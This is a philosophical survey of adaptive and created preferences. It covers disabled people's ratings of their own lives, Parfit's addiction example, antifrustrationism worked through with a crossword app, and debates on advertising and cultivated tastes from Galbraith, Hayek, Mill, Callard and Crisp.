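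The two men's histories also affect how the government can defend itself. It could cite Pavel as evidence that people who have seen the world like living in the town. It couldn't cite Anton's contentment, just as the airline that wouldn't hire women couldn't cite Ruth's. This limit isn't peculiar to adaptation, since it would also apply if the government had used propaganda to make Anton love the town.

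### How disabled people rate their own lives

Many disabled people rate their lives as good, and people without disabilities often find this hard to believe. Philosophers and health economists call the mismatch the disability paradox. Some explain it by saying that disabled people have adapted, and conclude that policymakers should not take the ratings at face value.

People imagining life with a disability can rate it far lower than people who have that disability do. In 1994, the rehabilitation researcher Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues surveyed American emergency staff about severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive after such an injury, while 92% of a group who had one said they were. 17% of the staff expected that their quality of life would be average or better, compared with 86% of the injured group who said theirs was. The injured group's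 figures may be somewhat too high, because people who had died or declined to take part couldn't answer, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of around 70 percentage points.

Other studies use a scale on which 0 stands for death and 1 for full health. In a 2003 review, Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson reported that the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. People without a colostomy rated life with one at 0.80, while people who had one rated it at 0.92.

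According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), disabled people do rate their lives somewhat lower on average than the population as a whole, though not nearly as low as many outsiders assume. The average doesn't show how the effects are spread, since a condition that causes severe chronic pain in a few people and barely affects the rest could have the same average effect as one that slightly inconveniences everyone who has it. Some of the difference also comes from poverty and discrimination, which wheelchair users would not face in the same way in a fairer society.

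The gap between insiders and outsiders doesn't have to come from adaptation. A nurse who imagines being paralysed may misjudge it because she thinks about the terrible first week and forgets that paralysed people also watch football and argue with their sisters. Patients and outsiders may also use the scale differently, so that a patient's 0.8 means "good for someone in my condition".

### Can adaptation discredit the ratings?

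Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who works on disability, has objected to dismissing disabled people's testimony as adaptive since Barnes (2009), *Disability and adaptive preference*. She distinguishes two things a critic might mean by "adaptive". If the word means only that a disabled person's preferences have adjusted to her options, it implies nothing about whether her life is good. A tall man's contentment with being tall has presumably adjusted to the fact that he can't be short. If the word means that she has come to accept something bad for her, the critic must already know that her disability is bad for her, which is the question her testimony was evidence on.

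The mistake is easier to see in another case. Suppose a man in a sexist society hears women say they are glad to be women, and replies that they say so because they have adapted to being the worse sex. Women in that society do have fewer options, and they can't easily change sex. But few people would think his reply gives any reason to believe that being a woman is bad in itself.

In a reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who disagree with her about whether disability is merely a difference, Barnes (2016) writes that she never accused anyone of begging the question, though people often describe her argument that way. To beg the question is to assume what one is trying to prove. A critic with separate evidence, such as pain or surveys of people before and after an injury, can argue that disability is a loss without doing that. But he can't offer adaptation as his only reason for discounting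 what disabled people say.

Disabled people's testimony also has limits as evidence. A man who has been blind since birth is an authority on how his life is going, but less of one on how it would have gone if he could see. A sighted person is in no better position to judge what blindness would have been like for her. So his testimony can show that a blind life is good without showing that it is as good as the life he would otherwise have had.

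Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, thinks the best explanation of the disability paradox is hedonic adaptation, the widespread tendency to get used to one's circumstances, whether good or bad. But she argues that a preference can have *adapted* without being *adaptive* in the critical sense, and that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences makes patients' adapted preferences irrational. Much of what patients do is an ordinary response to a changed environment. Someone who moves from Lagos to Oslo will also change her clothes, her habits and her idea of a warm day, and nobody thinks this makes her an unreliable judge of life in Oslo. Mitchell concludes that health policy shouldn't discount patients' preferences.

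But patients adapt in several ways, and some justify a higher rating better than others. A man who loses the use of his legs may become skilled with a wheelchair and take up the piano in place of hill walking. These changes improve his life by almost anyone's standard. He may also lower his expectations or forget how much he used to enjoy the hills. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* argues that separating the elements of adaptation explains why people feel torn about patients' ratings. A patient's single rating combines all of these elements. Mitchell's argument is strongest for new skills and interests, and weaker for lowered expectations, which worried Sen.

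The case against blanket dismissal applies to unhappy reports as well as happy ones. Some writers on disability argue that disabled people who rate their lives badly have adapted to a society that gives them poor options. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that we can't generalize in this way about either low or high ratings, whether we understand adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy or as a threat to well-being. An advocate who trusts a paralysed woman when she says she is happy therefore can't distrust her merely because she says she is miserable. He would have to ask about her own circumstances, such as whether anyone has offered her decent care at home.

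### Good for her now, bad for her then

Defenders of adapted preferences could go further and argue that even the worrying ones need not be bad for the people who have them. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be both prudentially good and prudentially bad, meaning good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the point in her life from which we judge it. Terlazzo relies on the possibility of transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that they come to care about different things.

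Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl hopes to become a doctor, and her parents take her out of school to work in the family shop. At forty she loves the shop, knows her customers' troubles, and would turn down a place at medical school. Coming to prefer the shop is a loss for the girl, because it means abandoning what she most cares about. But keeping the shop is good for the woman she becomes, and it would be cruel to force her out of it for the sake of her former ambition.

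This avoids having to tell the woman either that her life is a mistake or that she lost nothing at sixteen. It doesn't excuse her parents, and it leaves a practical problem for anyone who has to decide at the time, such as a teacher wondering whether to argue with them.

### Changing the person instead of the world

Baber thinks that a theory based on felt desires has an unacceptable consequence. If extinguishing a desire is as good as satisfying it, we should extinguish it whenever that costs less. If a government could either pipe clean water to a village for $100 a head or spend $1 a head on a treatment that stops people yearning for it, the theory would recommend the treatment. On Baber's own theory, the treated villagers still prefer clean water because they would choose it if someone offered it, so the pipes would leave them better off.

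But suppose the treatment changes the villagers' preferences as captivity changed those of the Stockholm hostages. With all the relevant information, they would then choose the muddy pond even if there were a tap beside it. Whether the government pays for pipes or the treatment, everyone gets the water she ranks first. If the origin of a preference never matters, a preference theorist can't say that the piped village is better off for having clean water, and the treatment costs $99 less per person. Baber's objection to the desire theory therefore applies to her own theory too.

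She could reply that the villagers have other preferences, such as not getting dysentery and not having their children die. This reply works in most real cases, because adaptation is usually partial, and a person who has stopped wanting one thing still wants others that depend on it. It fails if a treatment is thorough enough to change those preferences too.

Another reply is that the villagers would have refused the treatment beforehand. This seems important, but anyone who appeals to it is no longer treating the origin of a preference as irrelevant, because she now cares whether people agreed to acquire it. The reply also doesn't help with children treated at birth, who had no earlier preference that the treatment could go against.

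A defender may instead accept that the treated villagers are just as well off and say that the government violated their rights. That would justify stopping the government, but it wouldn't explain what the villagers had lost. Many people will think that they lost clean water as well as control over their own minds.

Dorsey can say this more easily than Baber, because he can drop the category of adaptive preferences without having to measure welfare by preferences. He can hold that drinking muddy water is bad for people regardless of what they prefer or how they came to prefer it. But anyone who holds this view has accepted the premise Sen and Nussbaum needed, that some deprivations are bad for people who don't mind them.

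Health economists face a milder version of the same choice. Ten years of dialysis are worth 3.9 years of full health by the public's ratings and 5.6 by the patients'. Using the patients' ratings therefore gives a health service more reason to keep them alive but less reason to cure them. Restoring someone to full health for those ten years would add 6.1 years by the public's ratings but only 4.4 by the patients', and the better patients adapt, the less a cure is worth by their ratings. If they adapted completely, a cure would be worth nothing on this measure, even if every patient would take it. Baber would count their willingness to take it as a preference that dialysis leaves unsatisfied. A patient who would refuse the cure is a harder case for her and better supports Barnes's view.

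## Does creating a desire and then satisfying it make anyone better off?

The treatment that made the villagers prefer pond water replaced a preference they already had. The best-known example of adding a new desire is in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit tells a reader who believes that satisfying desires improves a life that he will improve hers by injecting her with a drug that makes her crave another dose every morning. The drug will always be available. If she takes it within an hour of the craving starting, neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and she can then spend the day as she would have anyway.

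Many desire theories imply that he has done her a favour. Parfit calls a theory summative if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative number, depending on the desire's strength, and then adds them up. The addict would rather not be an addict, because she dislikes the idea and has to remember to carry supplies. That desire goes unfulfilled, but it isn't very strong, because the drug does her no harm. If her wish to be free of the drug counts for −20 a day and each morning's injection for +50, she gains 30 points every day for the rest of her life.

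Parfit finds it implausible that she gains anything. One repair to the theory would be to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have, such as the addict's craving. But people in severe pain strongly want it to stop, and they would prefer not to have that desire either, since they wouldn't be in pain if they didn't mind the state they were in. The repaired theory would therefore imply that severe pain isn't bad for them.

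It would also be a mistake to ignore every desire that someone else planted when judging whether a person is better off. If a stage hypnotist leaves a man longing for a blue bicycle, a friend who gives him one seems to make him better off. Once he wants the bicycle, that desire counts, even if the hypnotist did him no good by creating it.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, such as the addict's preference for a life without the drug, which she has before and after the injection. Her morning cravings don't count separately, because she already considered them when forming this preference. Parfit thinks the same approach helps with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. Each day of the endless life satisfies a few small desires, so its total desire satisfaction eventually exceeds that of the fifty years. But he would probably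 prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

### Four formulas and a crossword

A milder example separates the main positions more clearly. Suppose Nadia has never cared about puzzles. She installs an app, and within a few weeks she wants to finish its crossword every day. The desire has a strength of 5. Over the next year, she finishes the crossword on 300 days and is too busy on the other 65. For now, assume the app is free and doesn't interfere with anything else she wants.

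On the summative view, her welfare rises by the strength of the desire, *s*, on each day she satisfies it and falls by *s* on each day she doesn't. Over *m* days of satisfaction and *f* days of frustration, it changes by *s* × (*m* − *f*). The app has therefore raised her welfare by 5 × (300 − 65) = 1,175 points.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige thinks only frustration counts, a view he calls antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his claim that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". The formula is −*s* × *f*, so the app has left Nadia 5 × 65 = 325 points worse off. Peter Singer compares creating a desire to entering a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the desire cancels the debit. On the 300 days when Nadia finishes the crossword, she ends up where she would have been without the app, and on the other 65 days she is left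 with a debit.

On Parfit's global view, the daily count doesn't matter. If *g* is how strongly Nadia prefers a year with the app to a year without it, the change in her well-being is *g*, which is negative if she prefers the year without it. To apply this formula, we have to know what she thinks of the year as a whole.

On a fourth view, which Heathwood defends in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), satisfying a desire benefits someone only if they are genuinely attracted to what they want. He distinguishes this attraction from wanting in the behavioural sense, which only means being disposed to try to get something. In an example he takes from Justin Gosling, a man longs to go for a walk but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance. He chose the visit freely, so in a sense he wanted it most, but it had no appeal for him. Warren Quinn's radio man, a stranger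 case, is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, but has no enthusiasm for doing it. The formula becomes *a* × (*m* − *f*), where *a* is the strength of the attraction.

| View | Formula | Change in Nadia's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | *s* × (*m* − *f*) | +1,175 |
| Antifrustrationist | −*s* × *f* | −325 |
| Global | *g* | +40 if she prefers the year with the app with a strength of 40, or −40 if she prefers the year without it equally strongly |
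| Attraction | *a* × (*m* − *f*) | +1,175 if the crossword appeals to her as strongly as she pursues it (*a* = 5), +470 if it appeals to her a little (*a* = 2), 0 if she does it from mere compulsion (*a* = 0) |

The summative and antifrustrationist formulas also differ on what would improve the app. If its designers doubled the strength of Nadia's desire, the summative total would double to 2,350, while the antifrustrationist total would fall to −650. Under the summative formula, the app would still be a small benefit even if it left her frustrated on 182 days and satisfied on 183.

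But once Nadia has the desire, she is better off on both formulas if the app keeps supplying crosswords. If the company shut down the app while she went on wanting the crossword every day, her total for the year would be −5 × 365 = −1,825 on either formula. Compared with that, the 300 finished crosswords gain her 3,000 points on the summative formula and 1,500 on the antifrustrationist one. So someone can consistently regret that the app gave Nadia this desire and still think it should go on supplying crosswords.

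Adding and subtracting in this way assumes a scale on which a desire of strength 10 is twice as strong as one of strength 5. Such a scale would be hard to get from Nadia's choices. As Heathwood points out, if the strength of her desires depends only on which things she would choose over others, we can rank the desires but may not be able to say how far apart they are. The strength of an attraction may come in degrees, but it is harder to observe than a choice.

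### A red tree in Sydney

Fehige supports his view with an example in which we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. The summative view implies that we have done her a favour, because she now has an extra desire and it is satisfied. Fehige thinks that she is no better off than before. If the paint later washes off and she still has the wish, she will be worse off than if we had left her alone.

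The tree has nothing to do with Kate's life, which complicates the example. Parfit imagines feeling sorry for a sick stranger, hoping the stranger recovers, and never seeing him again. If the stranger does recover, it seems implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit therefore takes more seriously a theory that counts only a person's desires about her own life. On that theory, Kate's wish wouldn't count even if she had formed it without a pill.

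We can remove the complication by changing the wish. Suppose the pill makes Kate want very much to have been born on a Tuesday, and she was. This desire is about her own life, and nothing can frustrate it. The pill still doesn't seem to have done her much good, so Fehige's point holds.

People can acquire such desires without a pill. Heathwood borrows an example from Fred Feldman in which Lois, looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by one. If we measure strength by what she would choose or pay for, this is among the strongest desires she forms all day, and it is certain to be satisfied, but her day is no better than if she had heard nothing.

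Heathwood's explanation is that Lois feels nothing about such a remote danger. The attraction view therefore doesn't count avoiding it as good for her, and it wouldn't count the satisfaction of Kate's wish as good for Kate if she felt nothing about it either. But suppose the pill makes Kate delighted at the thought of the red tree. Heathwood believes that being attracted to something while thinking it is the case amounts to taking pleasure in it, so on his view the pill does her some good, just as a joke or a pleasant memory would. This seems right, though it also suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the enjoyment.

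### Can a new love benefit anyone?

Antifrustrationism has an attractive rationale. According to *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reasons to create them. Promises seem to work the same way. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but promising to touch your nose and then touching it doesn't make the world better.

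Antifrustrationism would also protect people from having their desires changed against their wishes. Suppose Nadia had asked the company not to try to change what she wants. On the summative view, enough finished crosswords could outweigh her wish to be left alone. For an antifrustrationist, satisfying the desires the company added doesn't count as a benefit, so it can't make up for ignoring her request.

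But the view is hard to accept when people are glad to have the new desire. Suppose a neighbour takes a retired bus driver birdwatching, and he comes to love it. Over the next year, he has 200 happy mornings on the marsh and ten when rain keeps him at home. Under the antifrustrationist formula, the happy mornings add nothing and the wet ones count against him, so it implies that the neighbour has made him worse off. It also implies that she would have done him no good even if it had never rained. The same reasoning applies to falling in love or taking up a trade.

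Fehige can reply that a new interest usually satisfies older desires too. Perhaps the bus driver was lonely and wanted a reason to leave the house. If birdwatching satisfies those desires, it removes frustration, and he may well be better off overall. This reply covers many ordinary cases, because people often take up new things when they are bored or unhappy. It doesn't cover a teenager who falls in love without having missed anything beforehand.

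If satisfying a desire only removes something bad and adds nothing good, a life in which every desire was satisfied would be no better for the person than never having existed, and a life with even one unsatisfied desire would be worse. Fehige accepts this conclusion. The formula also doesn't easily explain why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires yet about the decades she would miss.

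Singer's ledger makes the view easier to understand, but doesn't give us much reason to believe it. Satisfying some desires resembles paying off a debt. A man who drinks because he is thirsty may gain little more than the end of his thirst. But the bus driver seems to be doing more than getting rid of an urge to see birds. Fehige and his critics disagree about whether satisfying a desire does any good beyond cancelling the debit.

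A less drastic view would let satisfaction count but give frustration more weight. Nadia's 300 days of satisfaction and 65 days of frustration would cancel out if each day of frustration counted about 4.6 times as much as a day of satisfaction. We could then reject a service that often left people frustrated without concluding that ten wet mornings make it a mistake to take up birdwatching. But this doesn't help with Parfit's drug, because supplies never run out. The addict's cravings are never frustrated, so any positive value for satisfying them will eventually add up to a large total.

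### Global preferences that someone else produced

Parfit's global view gives a clear answer about the drug because the addict never changes her mind about it. In the cases he has in mind, a person would globally prefer the same life however their life actually went.

Suppose the drug also contained an ingredient that removes the regret. After one injection, the addict would decide that a life organized around the drug is best, and she would feel sorry for people who do without it. Her global preference would now favour addiction, but the drug would have produced this preference along with the craving. Something similar but less sinister could happen to Nadia if the app introduced her to competitive crossword solving and she came to want a life devoted to it.

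Parfit discusses how to compare options when a person would be glad of whichever one he took. He imagines choosing between a party and staying home to read *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, he thinks reading gives him the better evening. This rule recommends the altered drug's injection if it would make the addict gladder of her life than she would otherwise have been. On a summative theory, producing strong cravings and then satisfying them can count as a benefit. A global theory that follows this rule can likewise count producing strong approval as a benefit, though this may be harder to do and doesn't seem any better for the addict.

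A global theorist could refuse to count preferences the drug produced. She would then have to say which origins disqualify a global preference, since most people get their idea of a good life partly from parents and teachers. She could also let the addict's earlier preference decide, but whether an earlier self should have this authority over a later one is also disputed.

The global view is also of little help with small changes. Parfit leaves out the morning cravings because the addict has already taken them into account. But Nadia installed the app in a minute while waiting for a train, and may never have considered whether she wants a year with it. If she has no global preference about this, *g* is zero, even though she minded missing the crossword on 65 days.

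Heathwood raises a different problem. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you divert it onto yourself because you think their lives matter as much as yours. You prefer the outcome in which you die, but it is surely not the best one for you. A summative theorist can explain why, since dying deprives you of everything you would have gone on to want and get. A theorist who counts only global preferences can't use that explanation. In Heathwood's view, desire theorists can handle the trolley case by adding up future satisfactions, or Parfit's drug by appealing to global preferences, but neither approach handles both.

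### Compulsions that people enjoy

Heathwood thinks he can avoid both. The person who diverts the trolley does so reluctantly, so what she chose was not what appealed to her. Parfit's description of the addict doesn't suggest that she looks forward to her injections. She seems to want them only in the behavioural sense, like the man with the radios, and so gets no benefit from them.

But if the injections do appeal to her and she enjoys their effects, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits her, even if she wishes she weren't addicted. He thinks the word "addiction" biases us against this conclusion. In this example, she never needs a larger dose, has no side effects, doesn't worry about running out and gives up nothing else she cares about. He compares giving her the drug to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that she comes to love. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly defended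 cultivated tastes against John Kenneth Galbraith's criticism of advertising.

This is fairly persuasive if the drug really is harmless, and a hedonist would agree. It is less persuasive when the person herself strongly disapproves. Suppose Nadia enjoys each crossword but is disgusted with herself every evening for having spent time on it. Heathwood treats guilt or shame about an act as involving a genuine desire not to have done it, and he counts this desire too, but only according to its strength. If her attraction has a strength of 5 and her disgust a strength of 3, she gains 2 points on each of the 300 days when she finishes the crossword and loses 5 on each of the 65 when she doesn't. She ends up 275 points better off, even though she wished on 300 evenings that she hadn't done the crossword.

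Many people will think Nadia's disapproval should count for more than this, because it is her judgement of the habit and not just another feeling. But giving it a veto brings back Parfit's difficulty about pain, since a person in pain would also rather not have the desire that makes the pain bad. A defender of the veto would have to explain why Nadia's disapproval should have this authority when a patient's wish not to mind her pain does not.

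The attraction view also affects which days count as satisfying. In Heathwood's example, someone who takes a drug to feel relaxed and then feels nothing hasn't got what he wanted, because the feeling is what appealed to him. A heroin user may be different, because he may have come to enjoy the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug. Heathwood thinks this man gets a small benefit from the ritual even if the drug has no effect, though he may well be worse off overall because he wanted the high and dislikes having given in.

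Suppose Nadia wants to have fun with the crossword, and 120 of the 300 she finishes are dull. She then gets what she wanted on only 180 days and misses it on 185, so her total is 5 × (180 − 185) = −25. The app would record 300 finished crosswords in either case, but not what she hoped to get from them.

A harder case is someone who gets exactly what she wanted and finds it disappointing. *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment* treats this as a problem for theories on which fulfilling a desire improves a person's well-being, and uses conjunctive desires, which are desires for two things together, to help explain it. Perhaps Nadia wanted both to finish the crossword and to enjoy finishing it, and did only the first. This seems plausible for crosswords, but we shouldn't assume that every disappointed person had such a desire. Experiments could help determine how often people want things they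 turn out not to like.

### Adding a desire and replacing one

The calculations so far assume that the crossword doesn't affect anything else Nadia wants. Suppose she also wants to practise the cello every day, with a strength of 8. Without the app, she would practise on 220 days of the year and miss 145. The app might not affect her practice. It might take up her evenings, so that she still wants to practise every day but manages it on only 120 days. Or she might lose interest in the cello and want only crosswords.

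| What happens | Summative total | Antifrustrationist total |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 8 × (220 − 145) = 600 | −8 × 145 = −1,160 |
| Crosswords added, cello unaffected | 600 + 1,175 = 1,775 | −1,160 − 325 = −1,485 |
| Crosswords take time from the cello | 8 × (120 − 245) + 1,175 = 175 | −8 × 245 − 325 = −2,285 |
| Crosswords replace the cello | 1,175 | −325 |

Under both formulas, Nadia is worse off if the crosswords take time from the cello while she still wants to play it. The formulas give different results for adding the crosswords to a life that is otherwise unchanged. But both count replacing the cello with crosswords as an improvement, and the antifrustrationist formula ranks it above everything else in the table. That formula penalizes giving people new desires but not removing old ones, because a desire that Nadia no longer has can't be frustrated.

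*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of replacement, in which a device alters a person's brain so that she desires everything that actually happens. She is pleased with the world as it is, loses any motivation to change it and becomes lethargic. Her summative total could hardly be higher, and her antifrustrationist total is perfect because none of her desires are frustrated. Counting only real attractions doesn't change this result if the machine makes her truly attracted to whatever happens.

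The philosopher Richard Arneson has a less extreme example, a pill that would replace his attachments to the things he loves with desires that are easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* stresses that, unlike someone on Nozick's experience machine, he would have accurate beliefs about his life and relationships. By assumption, he would also be better off by every general measure based on his own attitudes. If those measures were all that mattered, he should take the pill.

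Replacing a desire raises an objection that adding one doesn't. If Nadia takes up crosswords and keeps the cello, she loses nothing she wanted, and the only question is whether a satisfied new desire is worth more than no desire. But if crosswords replace the cello, her total rises partly because something she cared about is no longer counted. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought the good consists in satisfying the wants people actually have, not in giving them as many satisfied wants as possible. Someone who agrees with Barry can object to Arneson's pill whether or not the new desires are worthwhile.

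Dorsey applies a similar idea to what a person has reason to do for her own sake. In his version of Arneson's example, a man who dreams of Olympic success can take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks the man has reason to pursue what he wants independently of the pill, even if taking it would make him better off. But if the pill would make him better off, it is odd that he should refuse it out of concern for his own welfare. People who think taking the pill would be a tragedy probably also doubt that it would make him better off.

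*The Desire Machine* proposes a solution on which he would be worse off. On this view, desire fits only what is worth wanting, just as fear fits only what is dangerous, and the better a desire fits its object, the more satisfying it adds to a person's welfare. If we also apply this weighting to frustrated desires, and the desire for crosswords deserves half the weight of the desire for the cello, Nadia's 1,175 points fall to about 588. She would have had 600 without the app, so replacing the cello with crosswords makes her slightly worse off.

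The weights can differ between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. But they can't depend only on how much Nadia wants something, because then the machine could change them too. A theorist who uses them has to explain to Nadia, who now loves crosswords and doesn't miss the cello, why her crosswords should count for only half as much.

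## Education, advertising and cultivated tastes

A music teacher seems to do much the same thing as Nadia's crossword app. Her pupil has no wish to hear a string quartet in September, but by June he wants to hear one every week, and she lends him the recordings. She has created a desire and then satisfied it, yet few people would deny that she has done him some good. If we were suspicious of all created desires, we would have to condemn her along with the supplier of Parfit's drug.

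### Galbraith and Hayek

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith came close to such a blanket suspicion. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) asks why rich countries treat ever higher production as urgent. The usual answer is that people want the goods, but Galbraith argues that we can't defend production as satisfying wants if it also creates them. Production creates wants passively when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively when producers advertise.

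Galbraith thinks wants can be worth satisfying even if their origins are odd. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he says, we should applaud whoever found the man the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying his passions stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith also imagines a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

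In the hospital example, full beds are no evidence that the town is lucky to have this doctor, but everyone he has run over still needs a bed. Similarly, the dependence effect weakens the case for creating wants and then satisfying them, but not the case for helping someone who already has the want. Galbraith's formal conclusion is only that we can no longer assume that welfare is greater when production is higher, and that it "may be the same". To show that creating and satisfying new wants adds nothing to welfare, he would need something like Fehige's view that satisfying a desire only cancels a debit.

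Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, thought Galbraith's conclusion didn't follow. Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agrees that people would not have most of their wants if nobody produced the goods. He thinks innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. But if such wants were unimportant, literature and art would be unimportant too. He adds that schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it.

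Hayek's example of literature refutes Galbraith's claim that a person's wants can be urgent only if they are "original with himself", at least if "urgent" means "important". Galbraith could reply that people can go without novels for longer than they can go without food. He could also say that novels are worth producing for their merits, not because people who have read some want more. Hayek's example is persuasive partly because his readers already think well of literature. A craving for scratch cards is just as much a product of civilization, but it would have been a weaker example. Hayek shows that created wants can be worth satisfying, but he doesn't show how to tell which ones are.

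Hayek also concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denies that any producer can. Each competes with many others, and people also copy their neighbours, so no one seller controls what people want.

This answers a charge against particular producers, but Galbraith was worried about production as a whole. Advertisements for rival soaps may cancel one another out while nobody pays to persuade people to buy less and take longer holidays. Hayek thinks the example of other consumers would soon offset pressure from any single producer. That requires people to see what others choose, and different influences to have shaped those others. Neither condition is certain to hold when each customer deals with the supplier alone, as she does with a recommender system.

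### Aristotle on learning to enjoy the right things

Aristotle asks whether a person's desires are good rather than whether someone shaped them, since a child has to acquire them somehow. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn the lyre by playing it. A child might at first share her toys because her father tells her to. With practice she finds sharing easier and starts to enjoy it, and eventually she chooses it for its own sake. Aristotle takes pleasure as a sign of how far the training has gone. Someone who turns down a third helping is temperate if she does so gladly, but not if she resents it. He thinks this training has to start before a child can follow an argument about why sharing is good.

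The main difficulty is that habituation can produce bad tastes as well as good ones. Aristotle notes that playing the lyre produces bad lyre players as well as good ones. The Deferential Wife also learned by practice and takes pleasure in what she does. Aristotle can say that she has learned to enjoy the wrong thing because he has a theory of what a good human life contains. Anyone who doubts that theory will want another way to tell good cultivation from bad.

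### Mill's experienced judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. These people must also be equally capable of enjoying both. If nearly all people who can enjoy both string quartets and advertising jingles prefer the quartets, then a teacher who cultivates a taste for quartets has given her pupil access to a better pleasure. This test requires no theory of human nature, and researchers could in principle apply it with a survey.

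But training can also reduce enjoyment of simpler pleasures. Suppose a woman opens an £8 bottle of wine every Saturday and enjoys it at 6 out of 10. After a tasting course, she enjoys a £40 bottle at 9 but an £8 bottle at only 2, and she can afford the expensive one once a month. Her total enjoyment over four Saturdays falls from 4 × 6 = 24 to 9 + (3 × 2) = 15. She may have been better off before the course, even if she is right that the £40 bottle is better.

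She doesn't qualify as a judge under Mill's own condition, because she can no longer enjoy both wines equally. Her verdict therefore doesn't count against his test, but the same condition may also disqualify many of the people who know most about wine. Those who remain may not be a fair sample either, because people who found the course tedious dropped out before they had learned enough to qualify as judges.

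Mill also has to explain why some people who once loved poetry give it up for cards and gossip. He says they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, often because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it, so they did not deliberately prefer the lower one. This is close to calling their preference adaptive, and it is surely true of some people. But if Mill says it of everyone who makes this change, no one's change of mind could count against poetry. He would need separate evidence of a lost capacity, such as a former reader who can no longer follow a poem she used to enjoy.

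### Callard on wanting to care

Aristotle and Mill tell us how to judge a taste once someone has it. The philosopher Agnes Callard asks how someone can rationally try to acquire a taste when they can't yet see what is good about it. She calls this process aspiration. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) explains it using her example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane.

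Brad wants a good grade in his music class and would be happy to get one without coming to appreciate music. Jane wants to value music for its own sake but doesn't yet. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Unlike Brad, she would reject a way of getting good grades that didn't also help her appreciate music.

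It is hard to say what Jane's reason for listening is. She would be pretending to a love she doesn't have if she cited the value of music, but citing only her grade would make her reason the same as Brad's. Callard says Jane has a *proleptic* reason, a single reason that reflects both what appeals to her now and the person she is trying to become. Callard adds in *Proleptic Reasons* that such a learner knows her appreciation is defective, and that we can't derive her reason from the desires she already has.

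Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors, cleared his mind and challenged him. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed new things to like, such as controlling his fatigue. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to continue, and only the balance among them changed. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that her learners respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them; most people who take up the piano, by contrast, like how it sounds.

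Whoever is right about that, aspiration helps explain why it seems wrong to compare Jane with Parfit's addict. Jane helped create her desire, and is trying to understand something by doing so. But the fact that she aspires doesn't show that what she ends up wanting is good. A recruit to a cult may also feel that she only half grasps its teaching, trust that more study will reveal its value, and treat her doubts as signs of immaturity. Katsafanas points out that Callard's learners all have people to emulate who already have the value in question, but the recruit has such people too.

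### Does persuasive advertising override autonomy?

Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, argues that one common type of advertising is wrong because it takes decisions away from consumers. He doesn't object on these grounds to advertisements that inform. If a notice about a sale leads him to a shop and he buys a jacket because he likes its colour and cut, the choice is his, even though he can't explain why he has those tastes.

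Crisp criticizes persuasive advertising, which works through subliminal images, repetition, or linking a product to unconscious desires. He imagines an advertisement in which a man dyes his grey hair and then appears in a position of authority, surrounded by admiring women. On Crisp's account, a customer who says he bought the dye to look younger really bought it because the advertisement linked it to his unconscious desires for power and sex. The customer could not accept that as a good reason for buying hair dye, so the advertiser has in effect made the decision for him.

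Crisp was replying to the philosopher Robert Arrington, who had defended advertising five years earlier. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington borrows Hayek's point that a desire can come from outside a person and still be their own. Arrington had not always liked Satie's music, but his desire for it was truly his from the moment it first hit him. He thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether they accept it. A kleptomaniac may disown his urge to steal, and Arrington disowns the craving for steak sauce that one very repetitive commercial gave him. But he accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising, as he shows by buying the same products again without regret.

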